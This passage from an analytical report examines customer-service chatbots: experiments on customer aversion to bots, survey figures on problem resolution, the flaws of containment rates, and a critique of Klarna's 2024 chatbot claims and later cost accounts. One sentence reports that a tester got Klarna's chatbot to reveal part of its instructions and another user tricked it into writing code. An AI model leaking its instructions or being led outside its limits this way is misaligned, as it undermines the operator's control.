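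The paper treats saving time as the rational benchmark and calls the shortfall "underutilization". But someone who dislikes starting over with a second person isn't making a mistake by waiting ten seconds longer to avoid it. If gatekeeper aversion is a preference rather than an error, the time a chatbot saves overstates how much it helps customers.

### Remedies that a containment rate would penalise

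Kagan and colleagues also tested two inexpensive ways to make the chatbot more attractive, with 427 new participants and the earlier comparison group. The first was to have the chatbot tell participants when it had no solution, instead of always offering one, right or wrong. With short waits, this raised the share of participants who chose the chatbot by 5 to 10 percentage points in choices where it was the faster route. With long waits, it made no clear difference.

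The second remedy was to display the average total time for each route. This had no clear effect when waits were short but raised chatbot use by up to 20 points when they were long.

The researchers also considered giving customers priority in the queue after the chatbot fails to help them. In the first experiment, people were more willing to try the chatbot when the queue after a failure was shorter. In a simulation based on the experiments, giving these customers a 10% shorter wait than those who had gone straight to the queue cut staffing costs by up to 14.7%. Using all three remedies together cut them by up to 19.7%. The simulation sends every failed conversation to a human agent, so none of these savings come from customers who give up.

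The abstract of *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, apparently the journal version of the paper, repeats the findings on aversion but omits the remedies. It adds that a company that fails to anticipate the aversion can invest the wrong amount in chatbots and staff.

A containment target would discourage companies from using chatbots that admit when they have no solution and pass the customer on, because the log records those conversations as transfers. If a chatbot offers a wrong solution instead, some customers leave, and the log records their conversations as contained. Participants in the experiment could not leave, so the study does not estimate how many customers would.

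For the same reason, the experiments measure reluctance to start with a chatbot, not the decision to abandon one. They still make it hard to treat an abandoned conversation as a success, because many participants avoided a chatbot that would probably have saved them time. If a company makes all its customers start with a chatbot, some people like these will look for a way past it and then telephone. Their conversations are almost no evidence of the chatbot's ability, but the plain containment rate counts them as successes.

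A company could at least separate out the conversations that ended before the chatbot offered an answer, since the chatbot cannot have solved the customer's problem in those. If a conversation ended after an answer, the company still can't tell whether the problem was solved, as with the Postal Service calls in which the caller hung up before the closing message.

### Rating the same service from a person and a bot

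Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, found that people disliked bots even when the service was identical. They measured how people rated service they had just received, whereas Kagan and colleagues measured which route people chose.

The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023) describes research in which participants were randomly assigned to a human or a bot. Some transactions took place in physical locations such as coffee shops, and others online with hotel booking agents and telephone companies. The researchers told some participants that their chatbot was a person, to separate the effect of the service from the effect of believing that a machine provided it. Participants who thought they were dealing with a bot gave lower ratings whether or not they were right.

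*How to get people to like your chatbot*, a research summary by the marketing newsletter Science Says, reports that customers at a coffee shop in the Netherlands were 8.8% less satisfied and less likely to recommend the shop when a humanoid robot took their order. In an online experiment, the drop with a bot was about 8.5%.

Castelo and colleagues attribute the penalty to customers' assumption that the company has automated its service to cut costs at their expense. The remedies fit this explanation. The newsletter reports that a 20% discount for using the bot reduced the difference in ratings to 0.39%. When the bot answered without delay and as accurately as the slower human, ratings were up to 55% higher than for the human.

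The two sets of experiments don't necessarily conflict. In the preliminary tests by Kagan and colleagues, participants decided how to spend the next 40 seconds or so, and no company stood to profit from their choice. A person can resent a company for automating its service and still use the chatbot if it is equally quick.

The bias against bots makes satisfaction scores harder to interpret. Alibaba's customers gave lower ratings in chats that its language-model chatbot attempted, although repeat contact did not clearly rise. If those customers could tell they were dealing with a machine, part of the drop may have come from resentment rather than worse advice. Scores can also overstate the quality of service, since the discount restored ratings without changing the service.

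*Human Versus Robot*, a field experiment with 200 participants at a hotel, found no difference between a human and a robot in guests' satisfaction or intention to return. Both were available at the same time, so guests who dislike robots could have gone to the human if they were free to choose. The robot also only gave out information, and people probably mind automation less when they have no money at stake.

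Castelo said in 2023 that many bots then in use could not help with most questions and often just transferred customers to a person. Some of the penalty may have faded as people got used to better chatbots, though Alibaba's fall in ratings in August 2024 involved a chatbot built on a large language model.

The age of the experiments matters less for the finding of gatekeeper aversion, because the researchers set the chatbot's success rate themselves. The highest rate they tested was 75%, so the results cannot show how people would treat a chatbot that solves 95% of problems. Kagan and colleagues expect the aversion to drop substantially once chatbots perform about as well as people.

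### How often customers say the problem was solved

Surveys of the general public can reach people whom a company's own end-of-chat questionnaire misses, including those who gave up. Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to managers, surveyed over 6,000 customers about whether they had solved their problem without a person's help (Gartner, 2020). It published a similar figure from a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers (Gartner, 2024). Gartner (2023) broke down chatbot users' results by type of request. Before designing their experiments, Kagan and colleagues asked 400 members of Prolific, a paid online panel, to recall a recent interaction with a chatbot or a human agent.

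| Survey | What it counted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2020 | All problems, solved entirely in self-service | 13% |
| Gartner, December 2023 | All problems, solved entirely in self-service | 14% |
| Gartner, December 2023 | Problems that customers called "very simple", solved entirely in self-service | 36% |
| Gartner, published June 2023 | Returns and cancellations by people who used a chatbot at some stage | up to 58% |
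| Gartner, published June 2023 | Billing disputes of people who used a chatbot at some stage | 17% |
| Kagan and colleagues | Recalled dealings with a chatbot | 34–42% |
| Kagan and colleagues | Recalled dealings with a human agent | 79–87% |

The figures of 13% and 14% understate how often people who try self-service finish there, because the denominator includes people who never tried it. The figures cover help pages and account menus as well as chatbots. In the December 2023 survey, 73% of customers used self-service at some point. If each customer had one problem, about 19% of those who tried self-service (14 ÷ 73) finished there. That is still low, and the rate barely changed between the two surveys despite several years of investment.

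The 2020 survey also leaves out customers who gave up without speaking to anyone, the group that a containment rate miscounts. Gartner reported that 13% of customers found a solution entirely in self-service and that the rest dealt with a human agent at some point. Taken literally, this means that no customer gave up before reaching an agent, which is hard to believe.

The breakdown by type of request is more useful to a company deciding what to automate. Returns usually follow fixed rules, while a billing dispute often needs someone with the authority to decide that the company was wrong. But the 58% and 17% include customers who used a chatbot at any stage, so a human agent may have solved some of their problems later.

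In the survey by Kagan and colleagues, chatbots were less likely than human agents to solve a customer's problem, but their users had shorter waits. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with a human agent. Satisfaction averaged 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for human agents.

Replacing the chatbot with a person would not necessarily double the share of problems solved, because customers choose where to take a problem and the two groups may have had different ones. Memory also affects the survey's results, since a maddening chatbot is easier to recall than a quick answer about opening hours. Customers whose problems the chatbot doesn't solve may still get help from a human agent. Suppose 100 people start with a chatbot that solves 40 of their problems, and human agents then solve 50 of the other 60. The chatbot's rate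 is 40% and the human agents' is 83%, close to the survey's results, but 90 of the 100 customers got what they needed.

A later and larger survey had less negative results. Datbot, a chatbot vendor, reports on its blog that Qualtrics surveyed over 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in late 2025. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general. This implies that around four in five saw at least some benefit, but it doesn't show how many had their problem solved. Qualtrics also sells customer-survey software, so it gains when companies worry about their service. A Qualtrics researcher attributed the failures to companies that use AI to cut costs. Customers in the experiments by Castelo and colleagues believed the same, but a consumer survey cannot establish a company's motives.

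### What customers say they want and what they do

The most recent large survey shows wide gaps between what customers say they want and what they do. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026, but did not name the countries or publish the questions.

In September, Gartner (2026) reported that 49% of these customers would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one, but only 7% had used one in their most recent customer service interaction. Eric Keller, the analyst presenting the results, blamed past experiences with chatbots that misunderstood people or made it harder to reach a person. He may be partly right, but the wording "if the company had provided one" suggests that some companies also had no chatbot, or that their customers never noticed it. In addition, survey respondents could say yes to a hypothetical chatbot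 without consequence, whereas the laboratory participants' choices affected how long they had to wait.

According to Gartner, only 27% of customers were prepared to use a chatbot again after one had let them down. If customers act on this, blocking a transfer has a later cost, which the earlier formula includes in *L* but does not show separately. Suppose a blocked customer would have brought three more simple questions to the chatbot over the next few years. If the other 73% now take all of those questions to a human agent at $6 each, the company spends an average of about $13 more per blocked customer, compared with the $6 it appeared to save by blocking the transfer.

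The share of people who say they will stop using chatbots is probably an upper limit on the share who do, since some will forget and others will use one when they have no other way to get help. Gartner found that the use of company chatbots has not changed significantly since 2022, so there is no sign of a mass departure or of growth. In the experiments by Kagan and colleagues, people who had used chatbots in everyday life chose the chatbot 13% to 26% more often than those who had not. This doesn't prove that experience makes people more willing to use chatbots, since people who like chatbots are more likely to have used them already.

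Customers' views on human agents are clearer. In August, Gartner (2026) reported that 87% of customers considered it essential for companies using generative AI in customer service to let them reach a person. Half said such AI made their dealings with companies easier, so many evidently hold both views. Customers unwilling to deal with AI most often said that being able to switch to a human agent might change their minds.

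Customers may want the option of a human agent without using it. The accommodation marketplace's chatbot transferred only about 8% of its users or sessions to a human agent. Many customers may value the transfer button as insurance. If so, removing it would worsen the service even for people who never press it. Containment rates could not measure that loss, because those people's conversations would end the same way with or without the button.

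Many customers now use an outside tool such as ChatGPT, either after the company's chatbot fails or instead of trying it. In their most recent contact with customer service, customers were about three times as likely to use an outside tool as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year.

Customers' use of outside tools such as ChatGPT can distort deflection rates. If ChatGPT explains how to return a pair of shoes, the customer may never contact the shop. A shop that compares this year's calls with last year's may then credit its own chatbot for the drop. Containment rates, by contrast, can fall even though the chatbot is as good as before. Keller says that customers still come to the company for transactions, account details and complex problems. If outside tools answer the easy questions, the company's chatbot is left with a harder mix.

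### Surveys of managers

Gartner also surveyed 1,303 senior leaders in several industries between January and April 2026. Heads of customer service put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, the highest share of the ten business functions covered, but only 24% of them could show positive financial returns across their AI projects.

Gartner did not publish the number of customer-service leaders in the sample. If the ten functions were equally represented, there were about 130, and the margin of error on the 24% is about seven points either way. The other 76% did not necessarily lose money, since some had presumably started recently or had never calculated a return.

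The return a company calculates also depends on whether it counts the customers it lost and the benefit of shorter queues. Keller attributes the disappointing results more to a mismatch with customers' expectations than to the technology. His explanation is plausible, but a survey of budgets and returns cannot test it.

In 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* cited the broadcaster CNBC for the claim that around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI had "experienced a costly reversal" and rehired workers. The article does not identify the survey behind the claim, its sponsor or the number of companies surveyed, so the figure deserves little weight.

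Even if it is accurate, it covers only companies that had already replaced employees, in any kind of work, so it would not mean that half of all companies using chatbots regret them. A company that dismissed 500 people might count as a reversal whether it rehired 20 of them or all 500.

Rehiring is also weak evidence that the AI failed. IBTimes UK mentions a Bloomberg report that some British job losses attributed to AI had more to do with wider economic pressures. A company that cut staff because business was poor, but blamed AI, would hire again when business recovered, however well its chatbot worked. To distinguish such companies from those whose AI failed, researchers would have to ask companies what happened to demand and service quality between the dismissals and the rehiring, and check the answers against company records.

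## Klarna's 2024 figures and what each one measured

Klarna is a Swedish bank and payments company, best known for letting online shoppers pay later or in instalments. In early 2024 it introduced a customer-service chatbot, which it calls its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's language models. A month later it published results that many other companies wanted to match. Sequoia Capital, an investor in both Klarna and OpenAI, opens its podcast *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* by remarking that every company it talked to was asking how to get "the Klarna customer support thing".

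Klarna had reason to want good news about its costs. Hogg (2024) reported in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* that the company had lost $241 million in 2023 and was reportedly talking to banks about a stock-market listing at a $20 billion valuation.

The chatbot grew out of a tool for Klarna's own staff. Siemiatkowski, Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, told Sequoia Capital that one team had built software to help settle disputes between customers who said a parcel never came and shops that said they had sent it. Within about two months of use, the tool had cleared a backlog that had always existed, so the team moved on to software that answered customers directly.

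Klarna required that customers always know whether they were talking to a machine, but a bug in early testing hid this from them in a few thousand conversations. Staff read the transcripts and thought the chatbot had done well. The situation was similar to the experiments by Castelo and colleagues, in which some people believed that a bot was a person. Customer ratings from those conversations could have helped separate the quality of the answers from customers' dislike of bots, but Siemiatkowski didn't give any.

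### The claims of 27 February 2024

Klarna (2024) announced seven main results in a press release after its chatbot had been live worldwide for one month. Each result could have a good or a bad cause.

| Claim | What it counts | Outcome it stands for | Not published | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations | Conversations, not customers | Demand for the chatbot | Number of customers; abandoned conversations | Customers find it useful, or they give up and start again |
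| Two-thirds of customer-service chats | Chats that the chatbot either took part in or finished | Share of work automated | Transfers partway through a chat | Most requests are routine, or customers cannot work out how to reach a person |
| The work of 700 full-time agents | Human agents no longer needed | Labour saved | The calculation | The chatbot answers routine questions, or customers stop asking for help |
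| Satisfaction "on par with human agents" | Ratings from customers who gave one | Contented customers | The scores, survey response rate, mix of requests and comparison group | Service is equally good, or unhappy customers skip the survey |
| 25% drop in repeat inquiries | Further contacts about the same problem | Problems solved | Starting rate, number of days allowed, mix of requests and comparison group | Answers are better, or customers give up for good |
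| Under 2 minutes to resolve an errand, down from 11 | Time from start to finish | Speed | Mix of requests; treatment of transferred and abandoned chats | Replies are instant, or customers leave early |
| $40 million profit improvement in 2024 | Forecast savings on outside suppliers | Profit | The budget, the chatbot's running costs and any lost sales | The same service needs fewer people, or worse service costs money later |

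Investors reacted at once, and shares in Teleperformance, which runs call centres for other companies, fell by 14% on 28 February, according to En-Contact's *Klarna, AI and the Teleperformance share price. A festival of fake news* (2024). The trade magazine called the press release implausible and asked why analysts and journalists were so lazy. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a promotional page about its customer, repeats the seven figures, so it is not independent confirmation.

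### Two-thirds of chats and 700 agents

Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that about 30% of customers did not use the chatbot, most often because the first thing they typed was "Agent". That is close to the third of chats that the press release did not account for. The two-thirds may therefore be the share of customers willing to try the chatbot, including some whom it later transferred. If so, Klarna did not publish its containment rate, which was lower than two-thirds.

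The same remark is to Klarna's credit, because a company that wanted to inflate its containment rate would have made it harder to ask for a human agent. Klarna promised in its press release that customers could still choose one, and it seems they could ask by typing a single word.

In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski explained where the figure of 700 agents came from. Klarna bought its customer-service agents' work from outside suppliers, and the number of agents it needed had fallen from an average of 3,000 to "a little more than 2,000". He told Sequoia Capital that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job, because the suppliers had plenty of other clients.

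Some coverage confused these agents with Klarna's own staff. IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago* linked the chatbot's workload to job cuts Klarna made in 2022. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that those cuts affected around 800 people, none of them customer-service agents.

He did not explain how Klarna had arrived at 700, as Gizmodo pointed out. As a rough check, if a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work about 6.7 million minutes, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. That is consistent with an average of 11 minutes per chat, because human agents often had several chats open at once. An agent with four open would spend just under three minutes of working time on each. The figures would also be consistent if most of the conversations were very short, or if many of these customers would never have contacted a human agent.

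The two claims together suggest that the chatbot took the easier work. It took two-thirds of the chats, but Klarna's need for human agents fell by only 23% (700 out of 3,000). If all 3,000 agents had spent all their time on chats, the chats left to them would have needed, on average, six to seven times as much work as those the chatbot took. The true ratio is probably smaller, because some agents may have answered telephones or emails and some chats may have passed from the chatbot to a human agent, but the chatbot's share of the work was still well below two-thirds.

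### From 11 minutes to 2

Siemiatkowski gave Sequoia Capital a convincing explanation of why the average time fell, although he put the earlier average at 14 minutes instead of 11. A human agent with several chats open keeps each customer waiting between replies, while the chatbot answers immediately. He called this the biggest improvement in quality, and customers who want to know when a payment is due would probably agree.

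So most of the nine minutes saved may have been waiting time. Cutting that time helps customers but saves Klarna little labour, because agents were already working on other chats during the waits. The nine-minute figure also doesn't measure whether the answers were better.

The comparison also depends on how Klarna measured the time. If the chatbot spends one minute with a customer and then transfers them to a human agent for another fifteen, Klarna could record one minute, sixteen minutes or nothing. The press release claimed that customers "resolve their errands" in under two minutes, which implies that Klarna counted only solved problems. Hogg reported the figure as the average conversation length, which would also include people who gave up.

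### How easy requests flatter a chatbot

In an invented example, a company gets 900 requests a week, 600 easy and 300 hard. Human agents handle all of them until a chatbot takes over the easy ones. The chatbot is no faster than the agents were on those requests, customers like it slightly less, and more of them have to come back.

| | Human agents, easy requests | Human agents, hard requests | Human agents, all requests | Chatbot, easy requests only |
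|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 2 min | 29 min | 11 min | 2 min |
| Average rating (1 to 5) | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Customers who return | 9% | 30% | 16% | 12% |

The company can compare the last two columns and accurately report that its chatbot takes 2 minutes instead of 11, matches human agents on satisfaction and has cut repeat contacts by 25%. But the chatbot handles no type of request better than people did. Across all 900 requests, the average time is still 11 minutes, the average rating has dropped to 4.07 and the share of customers who return has risen to 18%.

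The example is extreme, because it assumes that human agents answered easy questions as fast as a machine. Klarna's agents were almost certainly slower on these questions, so part of its gain in speed must be real. The ratings and repeat inquiries are harder to judge, because Klarna gave no reason to think the chatbot and the human agents received similar requests.

Alibaba avoided this problem by comparing chats of the same type in a randomised test, where ratings fell by 0.41 points. Klarna's chatbot may have done better, but without such a comparison, ratings could have fallen by that much even though Klarna reported equal satisfaction.

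### Customers who choose the chatbot

The chatbot and the human agents also served different customers, so their ratings might have differed even if the requests had been identical. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that people who chose to interact with the chatbot were "very happy" and found it effective. They may well have been, but people who choose a chatbot are the ones most likely to be happy with it. Customers who typed "Agent" rated human agents, if they rated anyone. Siemiatkowski thought many of them had nothing against chatbots in principle but were wary after years of bad ones.

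This self-selection probably raised the chatbot's scores. It could have lowered or raised the human agents' scores, since a customer who insists on a person may be angry about a difficult problem or relieved to reach someone.

On the other hand, if Klarna's customers shared the prejudice against bots that Castelo and colleagues found, a chatbot that matched human agents on satisfaction may have given better service than they did. Without knowing the mix of requests, nobody outside Klarna can tell whether the easy questions or the prejudice affected the satisfaction scores more.

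Klarna also used satisfaction to decide when to launch the chatbot. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the most important thing was for satisfaction to be at least as high as with a human agent, and that Klarna became less nervous about going live as the chatbot approached that level. This was a sensible safeguard, but it means Klarna tuned the chatbot with satisfaction in mind, so the score is weaker evidence about things it measures badly, such as whether a refund arrived.

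Klarna apparently had a better measure, which was how the chatbot's mistakes compared with people's. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the "key metric" was whether the chatbot made fewer mistakes than people on average, and that Klarna also checked that its mistakes were less severe. An error rate for each type of request, judged by reviewers who did not know who had answered, would have resolved much of the dispute over the chatbot's accuracy. In its press release, Klarna said only that the chatbot was "more accurate in errand resolution" and that this had led to a drop in repeat inquiries.

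### The drop in repeat inquiries

Of the seven claims, the 25% drop in repeat inquiries comes closest to showing that the chatbot solved problems, because repeat inquiries usually rise when a chatbot turns customers away without helping them. Klarna published this figure when it could have published only a containment rate, as many companies do.

Klarna's drop in repeat contact is less impressive if it counted only customers who came back within a few days. At T-Tech, nearly half of the improvement in repeat contact at 48 hours had disappeared by five days. Klarna's chatbot had been live for only a month at the time of the announcement, so Klarna could not have tracked customers for long. A customer who wrote in on 20 February, for example, had at most a week to come back before the announcement.

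The meaning of the 25% drop also depends on what Klarna compared. If it compared the chatbot's chats with human agents' chats, easy requests could account for the whole drop, as in the invented example. If it meant that repeat inquiries fell by 25% across its entire customer service, the mix of requests doesn't explain the drop well, because the total includes the hard ones. That result would be remarkable, because the chatbot handled only two-thirds of the chats. If those chats had previously led to two-thirds of repeat inquiries, and nothing changed elsewhere, repeats after them would have needed to fall by 37.5%.

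Klarna also improved its documentation because the chatbot depended on it. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that some of the manuals for human agents had been poor and that managers had paid them too little attention. With better manuals, human agents gave better answers too. A comparison with the months before the launch would therefore include the benefit of better manuals in the chatbot's apparent effect. Klarna could in principle have had part of that benefit without a chatbot, though by Siemiatkowski's account managers started to care about the manuals only because of the chatbot.

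The explanation least favorable to Klarna is that more customers gave up. This is less likely for questions about payments, because customers who owe Klarna money cannot easily stop dealing with it. But customers with a complaint about the goods can go back to the shop instead, and Klarna's records would not include that contact.

### Two outside tests

Few outsiders tried the chatbot before repeating the figures. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, bought something through Klarna and tested the chatbot within two days of the announcement. In an X post quoted by IBTimes UK, he called it "underwhelming" and said it "acts basically as a filter to get to customer support". He found that it repeated the company's documentation and transferred him to a human agent as soon as he asked for anything else.

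His longer account, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* (2024), is kinder. The chatbot always answered within 20 seconds and worked the price, shop and date of his purchase into its replies. It spoke Hungarian, his native language, as grammatically as a person would. In 15 minutes of trying, he could not get it to make anything up. He did get it to reveal part of its instructions, which listed topics on which it should stop and bring in a human agent. (Another user tricked it into writing computer code, so its restrictions were not watertight.)

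Orosz concluded that the chatbot could replace most of the first-level support staff, who answer basic and frequent questions, but that it passed anything more complex to a person. He did not find this revolutionary, because telephone menus had done the same job for years. An engineer told him that Citibank had automated 95% of its telephone support requests over two years from around 2008. According to the engineer, the bank noticed that the system annoyed people and exempted its most valuable customers from it. Citibank seems to have decided that the future profit it stood to lose, *L* in the earlier formula, was too high for those customers and acceptable for the rest.

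The second test came from Loris, a company that sells software for analysing customer conversations. In *Our Head of AI puts Klarna's chatbot to the test*, the tester also bought something and asked about the order. Klarna had advertised the chatbot as able to manage refunds and returns, but it effectively told him to talk to the shop. He suspected that this explained its high share of chats. Klarna only handles the payment, so many customers presumably ask it about problems that the shop has to solve, and a chatbot can tell them so in seconds.

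That answer may be entirely correct, and a human agent might have said the same. But the conversation can look successful on Klarna's measures even though the customer still has the wrong shoes, because it is short, needs no transfer and probably leads to no repeat inquiry. Loris nevertheless had a positive impression and thought Klarna's claims sounded reasonable if a few simple questions made up most of the volume.

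Both tests were tiny. Each man made one purchase and spent much of his time trying to provoke the chatbot, which ordinary customers rarely do, so the tests don't show how often it gave wrong answers to people with real problems. In both tests, the chatbot handled routine questions competently and stayed within its limits. Orosz was also transferred to a human quickly, which makes it unlikely that Klarna got its numbers by blocking transfers. Siemiatkowski conceded to Sequoia Capital that there were "a lot of complex queries that it doesn't resolve well today". The mix of requests therefore looks like a larger problem for Klarna's figures than blocked transfers.

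*Klarna Claims Its New AI Assistant Does the Work of 700 Full-Time* (Fisher, 2024) reported the announcement alongside a warning from Gartner that replacing human agents with such chatbots was "too risky, expensive, and difficult". Gartner preferred using AI to support agents. Klarna's approach in 2024 was somewhere between replacement and support, since about three-quarters of its human agents remained.

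### The $40 million

Siemiatkowski told CBS News that $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its outside suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. Both amounts were forecasts, so if Klarna had budgeted for rapid growth in customer requests, the saving would look larger than the fall in its actual bill. He did not mention the cost of running the chatbot, which Klarna would have to subtract from the saving to work out the improvement in profit.

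Dividing $40 million by 700 agents gives about $57,000 per agent. In The Pragmatic Engineer, Orosz calculates a much lower figure, $19,000, by assuming that the chatbot does the work of 700 agents around the clock, which would take 2,100 people in three shifts. That is close to two-thirds of 3,000 agents, but it contradicts Siemiatkowski, who said that Klarna still needed more than 2,000. At $19,000 each, 700 agents would cost about $13 million a year. The $40 million may be higher because the suppliers charged far more than Orosz assumed, to cover supervisors, offices and their own profit, or because it includes expected growth.

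By the end of May, Payment Expert (2024) was already reporting the forecast as a result, saying that the chatbot had "delivered annual savings of $40m". According to Fintech Takes, Klarna's accounts later showed that customer service and operations costs fell by $37 million in 2024, after falling by $47 million in the year before the chatbot.

None of these sums includes *L*, the profit lost when poor service drives customers away. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski acknowledged in 2025 that Klarna had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality.

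## Klarna's return to human support and its accounts since

In an interview Bloomberg News posted on 8 May 2025, a little over a year after Klarna announced its chatbot's results, Siemiatkowski said the company was recruiting staff so that customers could always speak to a person. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He thought it critical for Klarna's brand to be clear that "there will be always a human if you want". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* relays the interview.

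He admitted for the first time that quality was lower, although he put no figure on it. The promise of access to a human agent repeated an option customers already had in 2024.

It is also unclear whose quality he meant. He was describing how Klarna had organised "this", which could mean the chatbot, the outsourced human agents or the whole service. Many people took it to mean the chatbot, but in a podcast interview that month he also complained about the human agents. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports that he described outsourced agents as having "limited product knowledge" and following rigid templates. He now wanted skilled agents who understood and loved the product.

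If that description is fair, it weakens Klarna's 2024 claim that its chatbot satisfied customers as well as human agents did, because the human agents may have set a rather low standard.

### A pilot with two workers

Klarna was testing what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber-type of setup", in which people work remotely and log in when needed. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site that also summarised the Bloomberg interview, reports that the pilot had only two workers at the time. Klarna planned to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen users of its app.

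Siemiatkowski hoped that these workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents whom Klarna hired through outside suppliers, so the plan did not move any work from the chatbot back to people. Two workers were also too few to make any difference to a company with about 100 million customers.

The new arrangement could improve quality, since someone who uses Klarna every week probably knows the app better than a supplier's agent with a script. It could also save money if Klarna pays only for the hours when people log in. Klarna does not mention the pilot in its results releases for the third and fourth quarters of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so they don't show whether it grew.

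According to Mezha, Klarna expected its own payroll to keep shrinking, from about 3,000 employees to 2,500 within a year, partly because it would not replace people who left. In February 2026, Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reported that Siemiatkowski expected fewer than 2,000 by 2030. He said that jobs built on human connection would remain, but his examples were staff who deal with companies such as Nike and Shein, not with shoppers. Suppliers employ most of the human customer service agents, so these headcounts are weak evidence about customer service.

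By 20 May, Siemiatkowski had clarified that Klarna was not giving up on AI. March reports that he thinks AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment, more efficiently than people do, but that customers with complex problems tend to be happier with a skilled agent. He also said that the chatbot now did the work of 800 full-time agents, up from 700, so its workload had grown while Klarna was supposedly turning away from it.

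In September he told Reuters that Klarna had "over indexed a little bit" and had spent the past six months trying to correct course. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) takes this to mean that Klarna had put too much weight on using AI to cut costs, at the expense of service and better products. The remark was about the whole company. His example of a trivial saving, which he did not expect investors to cheer, was the roughly $2 million Klarna gained by replacing Salesforce software with its own tools.

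### Cost per transaction

Klarna published its results for the first quarter of 2025 later in the same month as the Bloomberg interview, and they were much more positive. CX Dive (2025) reported that customer-service costs per transaction had fallen by 40% in two years, from $0.32 to $0.19. Klarna also said customer satisfaction had held steady after the chatbot's launch.

Average satisfaction can hold steady even if quality falls in some conversations. For example, if 80% of conversations are easy and their average rating rises by 0.1 points, while the other 20% are hard and their average falls by 0.4, the overall average stays the same. Julie Geller, an analyst quoted by CX Dive, thought Klarna had probably kept satisfaction high by giving its chatbot the simple, frequent requests.

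A Klarna spokeswoman also told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had dropped by 25% since the launch. These appear to repeat the figures from February 2024, because a fall from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%. If so, they don't cover the chatbot's performance in the following year.

The cost per transaction was a new figure, but most of its fall came from growth in transactions. Klarna's service costs averaged $60 million a quarter in 2023 and were $51 million in the first quarter of 2025. If costs in the first quarter of 2023 were about average, Klarna handled roughly 188 million transactions in that quarter and 268 million two years later, a rise of 43%. Had costs stayed at $60 million, that growth alone would have cut the cost per transaction to 22 cents, which is about 10 cents of the 13-cent fall.

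Serving 43% more transactions for less money is still an achievement, provided customers ask as many questions per transaction as before. That is becoming less likely. According to Klarna (2025), its payment card made up 15% of all transactions by October 2025. Someone who buys lunch with the card every day makes hundreds of transactions a year and rarely needs help with any of them.

The cost per transaction also seems to have stopped falling. Klarna cited 3.4 million transactions a day in its third-quarter release for 2025, which puts the service cost of $53 million at about 17 cents per transaction. In the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) cited 3.8 million a day and a cost of $58 million, which is again about 17 cents. The daily figures are rounded and Klarna does not say what period they cover, so the actual cost per transaction could easily have risen or fallen by a cent.

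### The yearly accounts

The two-year comparison starts about a year before the chatbot's launch, so it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from changes already under way. The yearly accounts have a line for "customer service and operations", which may include work other than answering customers. The figure for 2022 comes from the listing documents, as reported by Fintech Takes (2025), and the others come from Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator.

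| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and operations | $287m | $240m | $203m | $207m |
| Change from the previous year | – | −16% | −15% | +2% |
| Change in cost per dollar of purchases | – | about −26% | about −25% | about −15% |

The last row allows for growth in the value of purchases customers made through Klarna. Fintech Takes gives this growth as 27% between 2022 and 2024, which the table spreads evenly over the two years. For 2025, Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* gives 20% after adjusting for exchange rates and the sale of Klarna Checkout in October 2024. The table's costs are not adjusted for exchange rates, so the figure for 2025 is especially rough.

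Fintech Takes makes the sceptic's case that costs fell by more dollars before the chatbot's launch than after it. The two falls were nearly equal in percentage terms, but the cost per dollar of purchases still fell no faster in the chatbot's first year than in the year before.

The chatbot could have saved Klarna anything from nothing to $67 million in 2024, depending on how costs would have changed without it. Klarna's forecast of $40 million is within that range. If costs had grown in line with purchases after 2023, they would have reached about $270 million in 2024, $67 million more than Klarna spent. If the cost per dollar of purchases had kept falling at the 2023 rate, total costs would have been about $201 million, slightly less than Klarna spent.

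Neither baseline is obviously right. The easiest savings usually come first, so the 2023 rate might not have lasted without a chatbot. But March quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that Klarna "was not necessarily the best company in the world" at telephone menus and help pages, so Klarna could presumably have kept cutting costs for a while just by improving those. March suspects that other companies have struggled to copy Klarna's results because many had already made these improvements before they bought a chatbot.

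Klarna may also book some of the chatbot's running costs elsewhere. Its spending on technology and product development rose from $389 million in 2023 to $486 million in 2025. Most of that increase probably had nothing to do with customer service, but any part that paid for the chatbot would reduce the net saving.

### The quarters before and after the launch

The quarterly figures are more favorable to the chatbot, which went live worldwide early in the first quarter of 2024. The table's figure for the second quarter of 2024 is the year's total minus the other three quarters, so it could be off by a couple of million dollars.

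| Customer service and operations | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $57m | $51m | −11% |
| Second quarter | about $48m | $51m | about +6% |
| Third quarter | $44m | $53m | +20% |
| Fourth quarter | $54m | $52m | −4% |
| Full year | $203m | $207m | +2% |

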